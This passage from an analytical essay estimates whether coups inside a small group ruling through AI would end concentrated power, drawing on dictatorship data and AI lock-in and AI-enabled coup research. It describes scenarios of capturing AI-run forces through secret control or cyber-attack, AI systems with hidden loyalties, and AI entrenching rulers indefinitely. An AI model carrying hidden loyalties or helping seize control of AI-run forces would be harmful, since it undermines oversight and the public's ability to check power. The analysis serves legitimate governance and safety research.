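These cases are better evidence for the effect of new generations than for the effect of removals. Stalin and Mao died naturally. The party's top committee chose Gorbachev as leader in 1985 after his predecessor died. Khrushchev was the only Soviet leader overthrown by his colleagues, and they replaced him, a reformer, with the more cautious Brezhnev. Insiders removed some of the contenders after Stalin and Mao, including Beria, and this may have helped reform. But the Soviet party ruled for another 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese party has ruled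 for half a century since Mao's.

North Korea is hard to reconcile with any general rule that authoritarian regimes soften over time. The Kim family has held power for more than 75 years, and the regime, now led by the founder's grandson, remains one of the most repressive in the world.

Another problem with using removal rates is that they leave out failed coups, which can also help end a regime. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in an attempt to save the Soviet order. Their coup collapsed within three days, and its failure sped up the end of the regime. The failed coup did far more to end party rule than the successful removal of Khrushchev.

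The objection has some force, but if replacing a leader makes escape more likely, that effect should be counted in the escape rate for later years, not in the year of the removal. It would also depend on the new leader having real freedom to change course, which AI might prevent.

### Preserving a regime's aims

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, explain how that might happen. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that people can. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values without error far into the future, and to have AI-based institutions pursue those values competently, with high probability, for at least millions of years.

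Human institutions drift because their members die and their replacements interpret the founders' wishes in their own way. Software does not have to drift, because an institution can copy it exactly and use error correction to repair damaged copies.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* sets out how rulers could build such an institution. They would write a constitution, train an AGI whose goal was to enforce it, and give the AGI the power to do so. They would store copies of the AGI in several places, so that destroying one would achieve little. The AI systems doing the daily work might change as they learned, so the institution would periodically reload the original AGI and use it to check whether they still followed the constitution.

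Suppose a member of the ruling group carried out a coup in a country governed like this. If the AGI enforced the founder's constitution even against the country's leaders, the constitution would bind the new ruler too, and his coup might fail at the outset. If the AI systems obeyed whoever held a certain office or password, he could give them new orders. Power would stay concentrated in either case. His control would depend on how the systems recognise authority, and a bad enough power struggle might leave nobody in control of them.

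*AGI and lock-in* supports the fifth premise only indirectly. It claims that a wide variety of values could feasibly be locked in, not that rulers are likely to do so. A constitution that required free elections could last as long as one that forbade them. A dictator might also not want to bind himself to rules he could not later change. The premise rests mostly on the simpler idea that AI systems built to obey a few people would remain useful to whoever replaced those people.

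Sole control might even make reform easier for a winner who wanted it. General Rodríguez had to keep the support of his army and party when he opened up Paraguay after 1989, and a reformer in a stricter regime might have failed to keep it. Someone who controlled the AI systems alone could order free elections and hand over the systems without asking any colleague. But he would also face much less pressure to do so. Unlike Rodríguez, he might lose everything by reform and gain only the satisfaction of following his conscience. The share of removals that led to escape would therefore depend unusually heavily on the winner's wishes, on which nobody has data.

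### Why permanence does not follow

Some writers make the stronger claim that AI-backed rule could last forever. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* predicts that increasingly powerful AI tools will make a seizure of power permanent once a leader has consolidated it. Forethought says more cautiously that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely, and 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) also treats indefinite rule as possible.

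The argument about insider removals implies that escape is less frequent than removal, but this claim does not follow from it. Escape would be less frequent if, for example, insiders removed a ruler every ten years on average and escape came once every two hundred. Even at that low rate, a constant 0.5 per cent a year, only about 8 per cent of regimes would survive for 500 years.

For AI-backed rule to have any chance of lasting for ever, the escape rate would have to keep falling. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rates in successive years, the chance that escape never happens is (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) and so on. This product stays above zero only if the rates fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. In another invented example, a rate that began at 2 per cent and halved every ten years would meet this condition, and about three regimes in four would last for ever. *AGI and lock-in* gives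 reasons to think that rulers could push the rate down in this way. We cannot tell from counts of past coups whether they would, since no past ruler had the technology.

"Permanent" can also mean two different things. AI might keep one ruler's aims in force forever, the outcome Finnveden and colleagues examine. Or power might stay concentrated forever while coups replace the ruler every few years with someone who has different aims. No set of values would then be locked in, but people outside the ruling group would still never escape its rule.

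Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, a figure he repeated on Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent. Both figures depend partly on how likely such a government is to arise, so neither is an estimate of how long AI-backed rule would last once it existed.

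## What the winner of a coup inside an AI-controlling group would inherit

A coup inside a group that ruled through AI would leave power concentrated only if someone could take over the systems it relied on. No such coup has happened. Historical evidence shows what new rulers inherit from human governments, but the claims below about AI-backed rule are conjecture, based on arguments and imagined scenarios published mostly in 2025 and 2026.

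### People can bargain with a new ruler

When Stalin's associates decided to arrest Lavrentiy Beria in June 1953, they could not use the security police, because Beria ran them. They turned to army officers, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who seized Beria in the Kremlin. In 1957 Zhukov helped Khrushchev survive his colleagues' attempt to remove him, partly by having military aircraft bring Central Committee members to Moscow. Khrushchev made Zhukov a full member of the party's top committee, then dismissed him four months later, fearing he had become too powerful.

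*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence as AI takes over their work, notes that security forces can overthrow a government, stand aside while others do so, or refuse particular orders. Any ruler who depends on soldiers faces these limits, including a new ruler who inherits the army.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain that most officers want to avoid fighting one another and end up on the winning side. A coup therefore succeeds once officers expect it to, which is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Those expectations can change again. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became very unpopular and handed power back because it could not run the country without the cooperation of the rest of society. An AI-backed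 ruler might not need that cooperation.

| | Officers, police and party members | AI systems that obey whoever holds control |
|---|---|---|
| Winning them over | Plotters must persuade enough of them to join or stand aside | Plotters must gain control, perhaps with the help of only a few people |
| Rewards | They expect posts, money or protection | They need none, though the people who maintain them might |
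| Unpopular orders | They may refuse, delay or warn others | They comply unless their designers built in limits |
| A new challenger | They may change sides if they expect him to win | They change sides only if he gains control |

The right-hand column describes an extreme case. A new ruler might also inherit a supplier he could not do without. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own most advanced systems, warns that governments could come to depend on AI for critical operations, which would give political power to the companies or individuals who control it. If the supplier could withhold repairs or updates, the ruler would still have to bargain, but with far fewer people than Khrushchev did.

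### Five rulers and three possible endings

In a hypothetical country, five people rule through AI systems that run the armed forces, the police and most of the administration. They are a president, a defence minister, a security chief, a finance minister and the head of the agency that builds the AI. Using force inside the country or removing a member of the group requires three votes. The defence minister gains the support of the security chief and the finance minister, and the three remove the president.

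**The winner takes full control.** For the defence minister to become sole ruler, the AI systems would have to accept the change as valid, and one chain of command would have to cover all of them. No colleague, supplier or foreign power could keep the ability to switch them off. He would also have to abolish the three-vote rule, which his two allies have good reason to defend. Once he ruled alone, they could not hold him to his promises, because he could replace them with AI, as Forethought warns. If they foresaw this, they might refuse to join him, or join only if the rule stayed. He might therefore need to deceive them or act when they were badly frightened.

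A coup leader might not need to control every system at the start. Davidson suggests that secretly controlling 10 per cent of the forces could be enough if the other 90 per cent were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The forces he captured would also work for him immediately, whereas a captured human garrison has to be guarded or persuaded. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber-attack on AI-run forces could not only deprive the defender of them but also give the attacker control of them.

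Coders might disagree about whether this coup ended the regime, since it would have replaced rule by five people with rule by one man. The country would still be under authoritarian rule, and it would have lost its only check, the need for three votes.

**Control is damaged or divided.** The president might have kept separate control of the police systems, or the head of the agency might have disabled the army's systems before the defence minister could use them. Davidson argues that a modern military would use hundreds of different AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that it might be very hard to bring them all under one actor's control. He also proposes a safeguard in which one company's AI operates a robot and another company's AI can shut it down. If rival factions each held one of these systems, they could block each other without either being able to govern.

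A stalemate could help people outside the group if the factions needed to recruit them as soldiers, technicians and police, because the recruits could demand something in return. But their bargaining power might last only until one faction repaired its systems. The factions could also fight a civil war or divide the country into two dictatorships. If nobody regained control, the systems might continue to follow old orders, or local armed groups might take over. In all of these cases the original ruling group would have lost power, but many of its former subjects would still live under someone's unchecked rule.

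**The rivals agree on limits that later spread power.** Each of the four remaining members might fear being removed next, so they might agree that nobody may hold sole control. The agreement would last only if none of them could defeat the others and each could verify that the others complied. By itself, the agreement would produce a safer oligarchy, as a similar one did after Stalin's death.

Power would spread only if the agreement gave outsiders a role. A group of four can split evenly, and if no member trusted another with the deciding vote, they might give that vote to a court or an elected assembly. One faction might offer outsiders political rights to gain their support. In Britain in 1867, a Conservative government competing with the Liberals roughly doubled the electorate. But British workers could already organise and demonstrate, whereas people under AI-backed rule might have little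 that either faction needed.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that AI could enforce a treaty between two countries if each could verify that the other's military and police systems obeyed it. A similar method might help factions that could not otherwise trust one another, and could also enforce an agreement to exclude everyone else. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, told Qureshi in a December 2025 podcast interview that she worried several powers might use AI-enforced deals to divide resources between them forever, though she was not sure this would be technically possible.

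We have no data to estimate how likely each ending is. But five people who distrusted one another would have reason to divide control of the systems from the beginning, which would make it harder for one of them to take everything. A rival seems more likely to gain full control when one person already holds it.

### The comparison with personalist regimes

If one person has sole control, AI-backed rule looks much like a personalist dictatorship, where removing the ruler by force usually ends the regime too. If this pattern carried over, a coup against an AI-backed ruler would usually end his regime, which seems to undermine the claim that removal by insiders rarely brings escape.

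A rough calculation strengthens the objection. After the Cold War, democracy replaced about half of the personalist regimes that broke down and about two-thirds of the dominant-party regimes. If, for illustration, nine in ten removals of a personalist ruler ended the regime, compared with four in ten removals of a party leader, democracy would follow about 45 per cent of removals in personalist regimes and 27 per cent in dominant-party regimes. Removing a personalist ruler could therefore be more likely to lead to democracy than removing a party leader, even though democracy is less likely to follow once a personalist regime has ended.

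The historical data cover every kind of breakdown, including uprisings and negotiated exits. Insider coups may lead to democracy less often than breakdowns overall, since the plotters usually want to rule, and democracy has seldom followed when a regime ended by force. A new strongman with a different inner circle can end a personalist regime and still rule without checks.

The comparison also assumes that AI systems would collapse when the ruler is removed, as a strongman's following does. Officials in a personalist regime often owe their jobs to the ruler, so the next ruler has to build his own following. An AI-backed ruler could have just as much personal control over decisions while relying on systems that his successor could use immediately. Whether the systems would work for the successor depends on whom or what their designers made them obey.

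### Systems loyal to an office

If AI systems obey whoever holds an office, removing the officeholder transfers control to his successor. Governments may adopt this arrangement because it resembles an ordinary chain of command. Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, published a discussion of how AI might serve as a presidential "oracle" across government agencies and centralise power in the president. A new president would presumably inherit this system.

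After a coup, an AI system would have to determine who held the office. When Robert Mugabe resigned under military pressure in 2017, a system that checked only for a formal resignation would have accepted his successor, while one that treated resignations under threat as invalid might have kept obeying Mugabe even as soldiers confined him to his house.

AI companies already have to decide who may change the rules that their systems follow. Anthropic has published a constitution that describes how it wants its AI model, Claude, to behave, and asks Claude not to undermine "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that the document understates how much power over Claude's behaviour lies with Anthropic, which keeps ultimate authority. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, argues that it is much too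 early to make the document hard to amend.

A company that is still learning how its models behave should be able to correct its mistakes. Under AI-backed rule, the same flexibility would let the winner of a coup rewrite the models' rules. Making these rules harder to change would protect both good and bad limits on power.

### Systems loyal to a named person

AI systems that obey one named individual most resemble the followers of a personalist leader. If that leader were removed, the systems might stop working, switch to an heir he had chosen, or keep carrying out his last instructions.

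If the AI systems stopped, the leader's rivals would gain an office without the means to rule, and control would be damaged in the way described above. Knowing this might deter them from attempting a coup. They might instead try to hold him captive and rule in his name, if the systems could not detect that he was acting under pressure.

If control of the AI systems passed to a chosen heir, the regime could survive much as a monarchy does. Plotters who wanted power for themselves would have to defeat the heir as well, unless one of them was the heir.

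### Systems with a secret loyalty

If the AI systems are secretly loyal to someone, the apparent ruler may not be the real one. In the imagined group of five, the defence minister might remove the president and then discover that the systems had obeyed the head of the agency all along.

A secret loyalty might also stay hidden for years. Davidson points out that someone could later invent a better test and find the loyalty in stored copies of an old system. In a ruling group, that discovery could start another struggle among insiders without giving outsiders more power.

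Hadshar describes a case in which a secret loyalty might help people escape. A well-intentioned company could secretly keep the ability to deactivate its systems if a government tried to misuse them to seize power. Audits that detected secret loyalties would make it harder for companies to stage coups, but they would also remove this check on governments. The company might also use its hidden control to rule, so escape would depend on the company's willingness to give up that control.

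### Systems loyal to the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers make AI agents obey human laws. It defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It calls government agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and warns that they might be much more willing than human officials to follow unlawful orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical review of the proposal, explains that agents would have to refuse unlawful orders even when breaking the law served the people giving them.

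AI henchmen would not resist a winner who had gained their obedience. But law-following systems might refuse to help with the coup, and afterwards refuse to treat its leader as the lawful ruler. A Lawfare article on law-following AI says that AI in high-stakes government work should refuse to violate a core set of prohibitions, including constitutional and criminal law. Such refusals could seriously obstruct a coup in a democracy.

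Under AI-backed rule, however, the rulers may write the law. If the law allowed three members of the group to order force against a peaceful crowd, an AI that obeyed it would keep the group in power. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests that an AI agent that accepted law as its own standard might respect the spirit of a law as well as its wording. That would not help if the law's purpose was to protect the rulers. An AI's loyalty to the law makes escape from the regime more likely only if the law already gives people outside the group some power and the group cannot change the law at will.

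An AI army loyal to the law could also block a coup that would have led to reform. General Rodríguez broke the law when he overthrew Alfredo Stroessner in 1989, so an AI army loyal to Paraguay's laws might have defended the dictator. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raises a similar concern about the American colonies, which broke away from Britain illegally. Davidson agrees that naive law-following could lock in too much. He suggests that AI systems might instead predict how supreme court judges would rule if they acted in good faith. This might work where courts had a tradition of independence, but it gives little guidance in a country where the ruler had always chosen the judges.

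Forethought also imagines a military AI trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict. If such an AI were in use during a coup, its designers might not know which side it would support.

### When AI preserves a founder's aims

Even a new ruler with full legal authority might be unable to change much if AI systems kept pursuing the founder's aims. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a hypothetical in which Stalin, in the 1950s, could copy his mind into a computer or train an AI to imitate him closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of him. Forethought argues that such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference.

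Khrushchev's reforms depended on colleagues who wanted the terror to end and officials who would release the prisoners. If copies of Stalin had held those posts, a reformer who somehow became leader could have announced an amnesty, but nobody would have carried it out.

The thought experiment assumes that the copies would cooperate. The real Stalin killed many of his colleagues because he thought they might betray him, and a government of people like him might be unstable. A ruler who wanted continuity would probably do better with systems trained to pursue his policies but not to try to replace him.

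In a less extreme version, a human successor might control spending and foreign policy while AI systems kept running the police and the courts as the founder had wished. He would then be able to change less than Khrushchev did, even if his coup had replaced everyone in the ruling group.

### Whether a new ruler could still loosen the system

The outside pressures that pushed some past rulers to reform could be much weaker under AI-backed rule, though not everyone thinks AI will strengthen dictators. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. The technology crosses borders easily, and autonomous AI agents could act against a regime that could not punish them as it punishes people. Automation would also leave many citizens redundant and disaffected.

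This argument is strongest where the government does not control the most capable AI. If people abroad or in private companies had comparable systems, a small group's power would be less complete than the definition of AI-backed rule suggests. Disaffection alone matters less, because millions of unemployed citizens might hate a ruler who needed neither their work nor their taxes and still be unable to make him share power.

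Foreign rivals could remain important unless, as Hadshar fears, a single power came to dominate the world. If there were still several powerful states, the winner of a coup might loosen the system to gain recognition or to keep up with freer countries. He would have less reason to do so if AI-enforced treaties guaranteed his territory.

If all outside pressure disappeared, whether the regime relaxed its control would depend mainly on what the ruler wanted. Forethought accepts that even a world dictator might later give up power. But it argues that a dictator would never have to hear opposing views, and that people who reach such a position are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

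Repeated coups might eventually bring a willing reformer to power. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each new ruler had an independent 5 per cent chance of giving up control. The chance that at least one of 20 successive rulers would do so is then about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). In practice the chances would not be independent, because people who win coups may share a strong desire for power, and each ruler could make reform harder for the next.

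Forethought calls one version of this process "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. If AI-backed rule developed this way, what the winner of a coup inherited would depend heavily on when the coup happened. Early on, a reformer might still find human officers and technicians to help him, and rival states that wanted him to succeed. After several decades, he might face systems designed to stop any ruler from giving up control, and a population that his predecessors had shaped to approve of their rule.

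## From removal rates to a chance of escape: a worked estimate

The annual rate of escape is *r* × *s* × *d*, where *r* is the number of removals per year, *s* is the share of removals that end the regime, and *d* is the share of those regime ends that also end concentrated power. The earlier formula for insider removals used a single share in place of *s* and *d*.

To find the chance of escape within *T* years, divide the period into many short intervals. In each one the chance of no escape is slightly below 1, and multiplying these chances together gives the chance of no escape in the whole period. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches exp(−*r* × *s* × *d* × *T*), where exp means a power of the number *e*, about 2.718. The chance of at least one escape is therefore:

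1 − exp(−*r* × *s* × *d* × *T*)

This assumes that the rates stay constant and that each removal has the same chance of bringing escape, whatever came before it.

The historical values come from Geddes and colleagues' data. Dictators last about seven years on average, so *r* is 1/7. About 45 per cent of leadership changes end the regime, so *s* is 0.45. Democracy follows somewhat fewer than half of regime ends, so *d* is roughly 0.5. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with removals ten times rarer, as they might be if AI made rulers much harder to overthrow.

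| Event | Annual rate | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 20 years if removals are ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the leader | 14.3% | 94% | 25% |
| End of the regime | 6.4% | 72% | 12% |
| Escape | 3.2% | 47% | 6% |

A forecaster who counted every removal as an escape would overstate the chance of escape about twofold at the historical rate and about fourfold at the lower rate.

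### Why the overstatement grows as removals become rarer

The annual rate of removal is 4.4 times the annual rate of escape in both cases, because 1 ÷ (0.45 × 0.5) is about 4.4. The chances over 20 years differ by a smaller factor because no chance can exceed 100 per cent. At the historical rate, a country would have about three removals in 20 years. Only the first counts towards the chance of at least one removal, but each of the three is an opportunity for escape.

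If removals are ten times rarer, most countries see none in 20 years and few see more than one. Repeated removals then do little to reduce the overstatement, which comes close to its maximum of 4.4.

These chances depend only on *r* multiplied by *T*, so 20 years at the low rate are equivalent to two years at the historical rate. Over 200 years at the low rate, the chance of removal would again be 94 per cent and the chance of escape 47 per cent. The overstatement is therefore worst for forecasts that cover a short period relative to the average time between removals.

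### How far to trust the historical values

A value of 0.5 for *d* is slightly high. Lowering it to 0.45 reduces the 20-year chance of escape from 47 to 44 per cent.

The removal rate may also be too high. *all_gwf_periods* lists 57 of the 280 regimes as still in power at the end of 2010, so 223 had ended. If all 4,587 yearly observations in the data set are years of dictatorship, regimes ended at a rate of 4.9 per cent a year rather than 6.4 per cent. The chance of escape within 20 years would then be about 38 per cent. An average of seven years in office probably makes rulers look easier to remove than they are, if it underweights those who had not yet fallen.

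The length of autocratic spells offers another check, one that requires no assumption about leaders. The median spell based on Polity scores is 28 years, which implies that 39 per cent of spells end within 20 years if the rate of ending is constant. The 23-year median from the rival data set implies 45 per cent. The first estimate of 47 per cent is therefore about the right size but probably a little high.

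Assuming constant rates is a larger simplification. A ruler's risk of removal changes with his time in office and, as Sudduth and Bell found, with how he came to power. The mix of regimes also changes. Military regimes made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but under 10 per cent by the time Kendall-Taylor and Frantz wrote *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*. They think this decline helped reduce the share of leaders who fell to coups.

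Averaging fragile and durable regimes together also distorts the estimated chance of escape. Suppose that half of all dictatorships had an escape rate of 6 per cent a year and the other half 0.4 per cent. The average would still be 3.2 per cent, but only 39 per cent of the countries would escape within 20 years, because the fragile half would tend to escape early and those remaining would mostly be durable. AI-backed rule, if it worked as its designers hoped, would belong in the durable half.

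Democracy is also only a proxy for escape, because it is unclear who would control the AI systems after an election, and a new democracy may not last. Nepal became a democracy in 1991, returned to dictatorship in 2002 and became a democracy again in 2006. The formula gives the chance that a country escapes at least once by year 20, which is higher than the chance that it is free in year 20.

### Narrowing the estimate to insiders

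The averages so far include revolts, elections and invasions, but the argument about AI-backed rule concerns removals by insiders. QoG's *Regime Failure*, a Swedish research institute's guide to the data, lists nine ways a regime can end. *all_gwf_periods* gives counts for the five most common, which the table combines into four groups.

| How the regime ended | Regimes | Share of the 223 |
|---|---|---|
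| Military coup | 77 | 35% |
| Competitive election that the incumbents lost or did not contest | 59 | 26% |
| Popular uprising | 38 | 17% |
| Insurgency or civil war | 17 | 8% |
| All other endings | 32 | 14% |

The last row combines rule changes by insiders, new leaders who rewrote the rules and stayed in power, foreign invasions, and states that ceased to exist or lost control of their territory. At least three of the 32 were foreign occupations. Insiders therefore directly ended between 35 and 48 per cent of the regimes. They also helped bring about some of the elections, since juntas often negotiate their own exit.

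Coups offer the clearest data. They ended 77 regimes, at about 1.7 per cent a year. Many other coups, called reshuffling coups, removed only the leader. If the split was the same as in Aksoy and colleagues' list, with 40 reshuffling coups for every 38 that ended a regime, coups removed dictators at about 3.4 per cent a year.

For the next step, Wright, Geddes and two co-authors give the outcomes of successful coups against dictatorships in an article for Good Authority.

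| Outcome of the coup | During the Cold War | Since the Cold War |
|---|---|---|
| Same regime, new leader | 32% | 10% |
| New dictatorship | 56% | 50% |
| Democracy | 12% | 40% |

Among coups that ended the regime, democracy followed 18 per cent during the Cold War (12 out of 68) and 44 per cent afterwards (40 out of 90). A rough estimate for coups alone puts the chance that one removes the dictator within 20 years at about 50 per cent, and the chance that one ends the regime at about 29 per cent. The chance that one brings democracy is about 6 per cent using the Cold War share and 14 per cent using the later share. The 14 per cent figure is probably too high, because it combines the recent share of democracies with a long-run average that includes decades when coups were more common.

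The overstatement for coups is thus between about three and a half times and nine times, larger than for removals in general.

Estimates differ on how often a coup leaves the regime in place. Good Authority puts the share since the Cold War at 10 per cent, while six of the 13 coups from 1990 to 2006 on Aksoy and colleagues' list left the regime in place. Good Authority counts 49 coup attempts since 1989, including failures, so its 10 per cent must represent fewer than five coups. The two counts therefore cannot rest on the same events and classifications. Using Good Authority's Cold War split instead would lower the 20-year chance of removal by coup from 50 to 39 per cent. The estimate also omits removals carried out without soldiers, such as Khrushchev's. Including them would raise the removal rate more than the escape rate.

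In the past, coups removed dictators at 3.4 per cent a year, and dictatorships gave way to democracy by all routes at about 2.4 per cent a year. Anyone who used the coup rate to predict escape would have been only moderately wrong, but largely by luck, because most escapes did not come from coups. If AI closed the other routes and changed nothing else, coups would continue at 3.4 per cent a year while the escape rate fell to between 0.3 and 0.7 per cent.

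### Openings that follow a reshuffle

A reshuffle can make a later opening more likely, but a long-run average escape rate already includes this effect, so adding a bonus for it would count it twice.

In Paraguay, for example, *all_gwf_periods* dates the regime from 1954 to 1993, so the 1989 coup against Stroessner counts as a removal that did not end the regime. Rodríguez's handover to an elected civilian in 1993 counts as a second change of leader, one that ended the regime and brought democracy. The historical values of *s* and *d* therefore already include the transition that followed the coup, and a forecaster who gave the coup extra credit for that transition would count it twice.

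A forecaster can still separate the effect of a recent reshuffle by using one rate for the years that follow one and another for all other years. Suppose, as an invented example, that a third of all years of dictatorship follow a recent reshuffle and that escape is twice as likely in those years. For the average to be 3.2 per cent, the rate must be 4.8 per cent after a reshuffle and 2.4 per cent in other years. If the forecaster instead used 3.2 per cent for other years and doubled it after a reshuffle, the average would rise to about 4.3 per cent, a third too high.

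The higher rate is useful when we know a reshuffle has just happened. An adjustment would also make sense if AI changed how often reshuffles occur or how much they weaken a regime.

### Different values for *s* and *d*

The right values of *s* and *d* depend on what kind of regime AI-backed rule would resemble. For a personalist dictatorship since the Cold War, *s* might be 0.9, as in the earlier illustration, and *d* about 0.5.

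For the whole period since 1946, *d* was probably lower. Geddes and colleagues report that coercion ended more than 80 per cent of personalist regimes. If forced and unforced endings each led to democracy as often in these regimes as in dictatorships generally, *d* was about 0.3.

The estimate needs much lower values for a ruling group whose AI systems would serve any successor. The table uses guesses of one in five for the chance that removing a leader ends the regime, and one in four for the chance that the end of the regime brings escape.

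| Case | *s* | *d* | Removals per escape | Escape within 20 years, historical removal rate | Escape within 20 years, removals ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 0.45 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 47% | 6% |
| Personalist regime, since the Cold War | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 72% | 12% |
| Personalist regime, since 1946 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 54% | 7% |
| Successor inherits control whole | 0.2 | 0.25 | 20 | 13% | 1% |
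| Every removal brings escape | 1 | 1 | 1 | 94% | 25% |

Every row uses the same removal rates, so the differences between rows come only from *s* and *d*. Actual removal rates would vary too. Associates who depended on the system might challenge a ruler less often if the ruler's fall was likely to destroy the whole system.

Monarchies are the nearest historical parallel to a group that inherits control intact. Of the 12 collapses, only the two in Nepal led to democracy. At yearly rates of 5 per cent for the removal of a monarch and 2 per cent for the end of a monarchy, the chance within 20 years is 63 per cent for removal, 33 per cent for the end of the monarchy and 6 per cent for democracy. Using the removal rate to estimate the chance of escape would therefore overstate it about tenfold. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 12 collapses, but it shows that the low values in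 the table are not far outside historical experience.

### What would remove the overstatement

The overstatement disappears if every removal brings escape, so that *s* and *d* both equal 1. No type of dictatorship in the data comes close to having both values at 1. In personalist regimes, *s* is close to 1, but *d* is about 0.5 or lower.

Escapes brought about by people outside the ruling group could also close the gap between removals and escapes. With removals at 3.4 per cent a year and escapes through coups at an estimated 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, other routes would have to supply another 2.7 to 3.1 points. Uprisings, insurgencies and elections together ended regimes at about 2.5 per cent a year, and some of those endings led to new dictatorships, so the outside routes would have to work somewhat better under AI-backed rule than they did in the past. If AI also made insider removals ten times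 rarer, the outside routes would need to supply only about 0.3 points a year. Someone who expects insiders to be almost powerless but the public or foreign states to keep some influence could therefore reasonably think that the historical argument errs in the other direction, by understating the chance of escape.

The gap between the chance of removal and the chance of escape also narrows over time. At the historical values, removal is virtually certain over 100 years and the chance of escape is 96 per cent. This holds only if the rates stay constant, and a ruler with AI would have strong reason to use those years to lower them.

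### Clare's estimate for stable totalitarianism

Clare's estimate for 80,000 Hours, which covers roughly the next century, multiplies three guesses:

- a 25 per cent chance that future technology, particularly AI, makes it possible for a ruler to entrench himself
- a 25 per cent chance that a leader or group tries to do so
- a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds, which includes gaining a decisive advantage over rivals

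The product is about 0.3 per cent, which he gives as 1 in 330. He stresses that he is uncertain about all three numbers and invites readers to substitute their own.

Clare explains his 5 per cent estimate by the technical difficulty of entrenchment and the resistance he expects from the rest of the world. He also discusses the succession problem, which may have influenced the estimate, but he does not calculate the figure from historical rates of coups or deaths in office. Correcting those rates therefore gives no direct reason to change his estimate.

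The figure seems to have changed for other reasons. Commenting on 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* in an online forum, Althaus cited its estimate as about 1 in 30,000, some 90 times lower than the current one. The forum version mentions updates in response to feedback, so he may have read an earlier calculation. He thought the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling a sizeable part of humanity's future was considerably higher than the figure he cited.

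Judging by his stated conditions, Caplan's 5 per cent estimate for a lasting world totalitarian government doesn't use removal rates either. 80,000 Hours quotes him as lowering it to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raising it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. His estimate depends on the strength of outside competition, which the coup figures leave out.

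Removal rates would matter a great deal if someone did use them to set Clare's third number. If removals were ten times rarer than in the past, a forecaster who treated each one as an escape would put a regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years at about 1 in 1.6 million. The estimate rises to 4 per cent with the historical *s* and *d*, and to 49 per cent with the values for a successor who inherits full control. A constant rate over a thousand years is not a reliable assumption. But treating every removal as an escape, which overstates a 20-year chance of escape by a factor of four, can also make very long-lasting rule look practically impossible.
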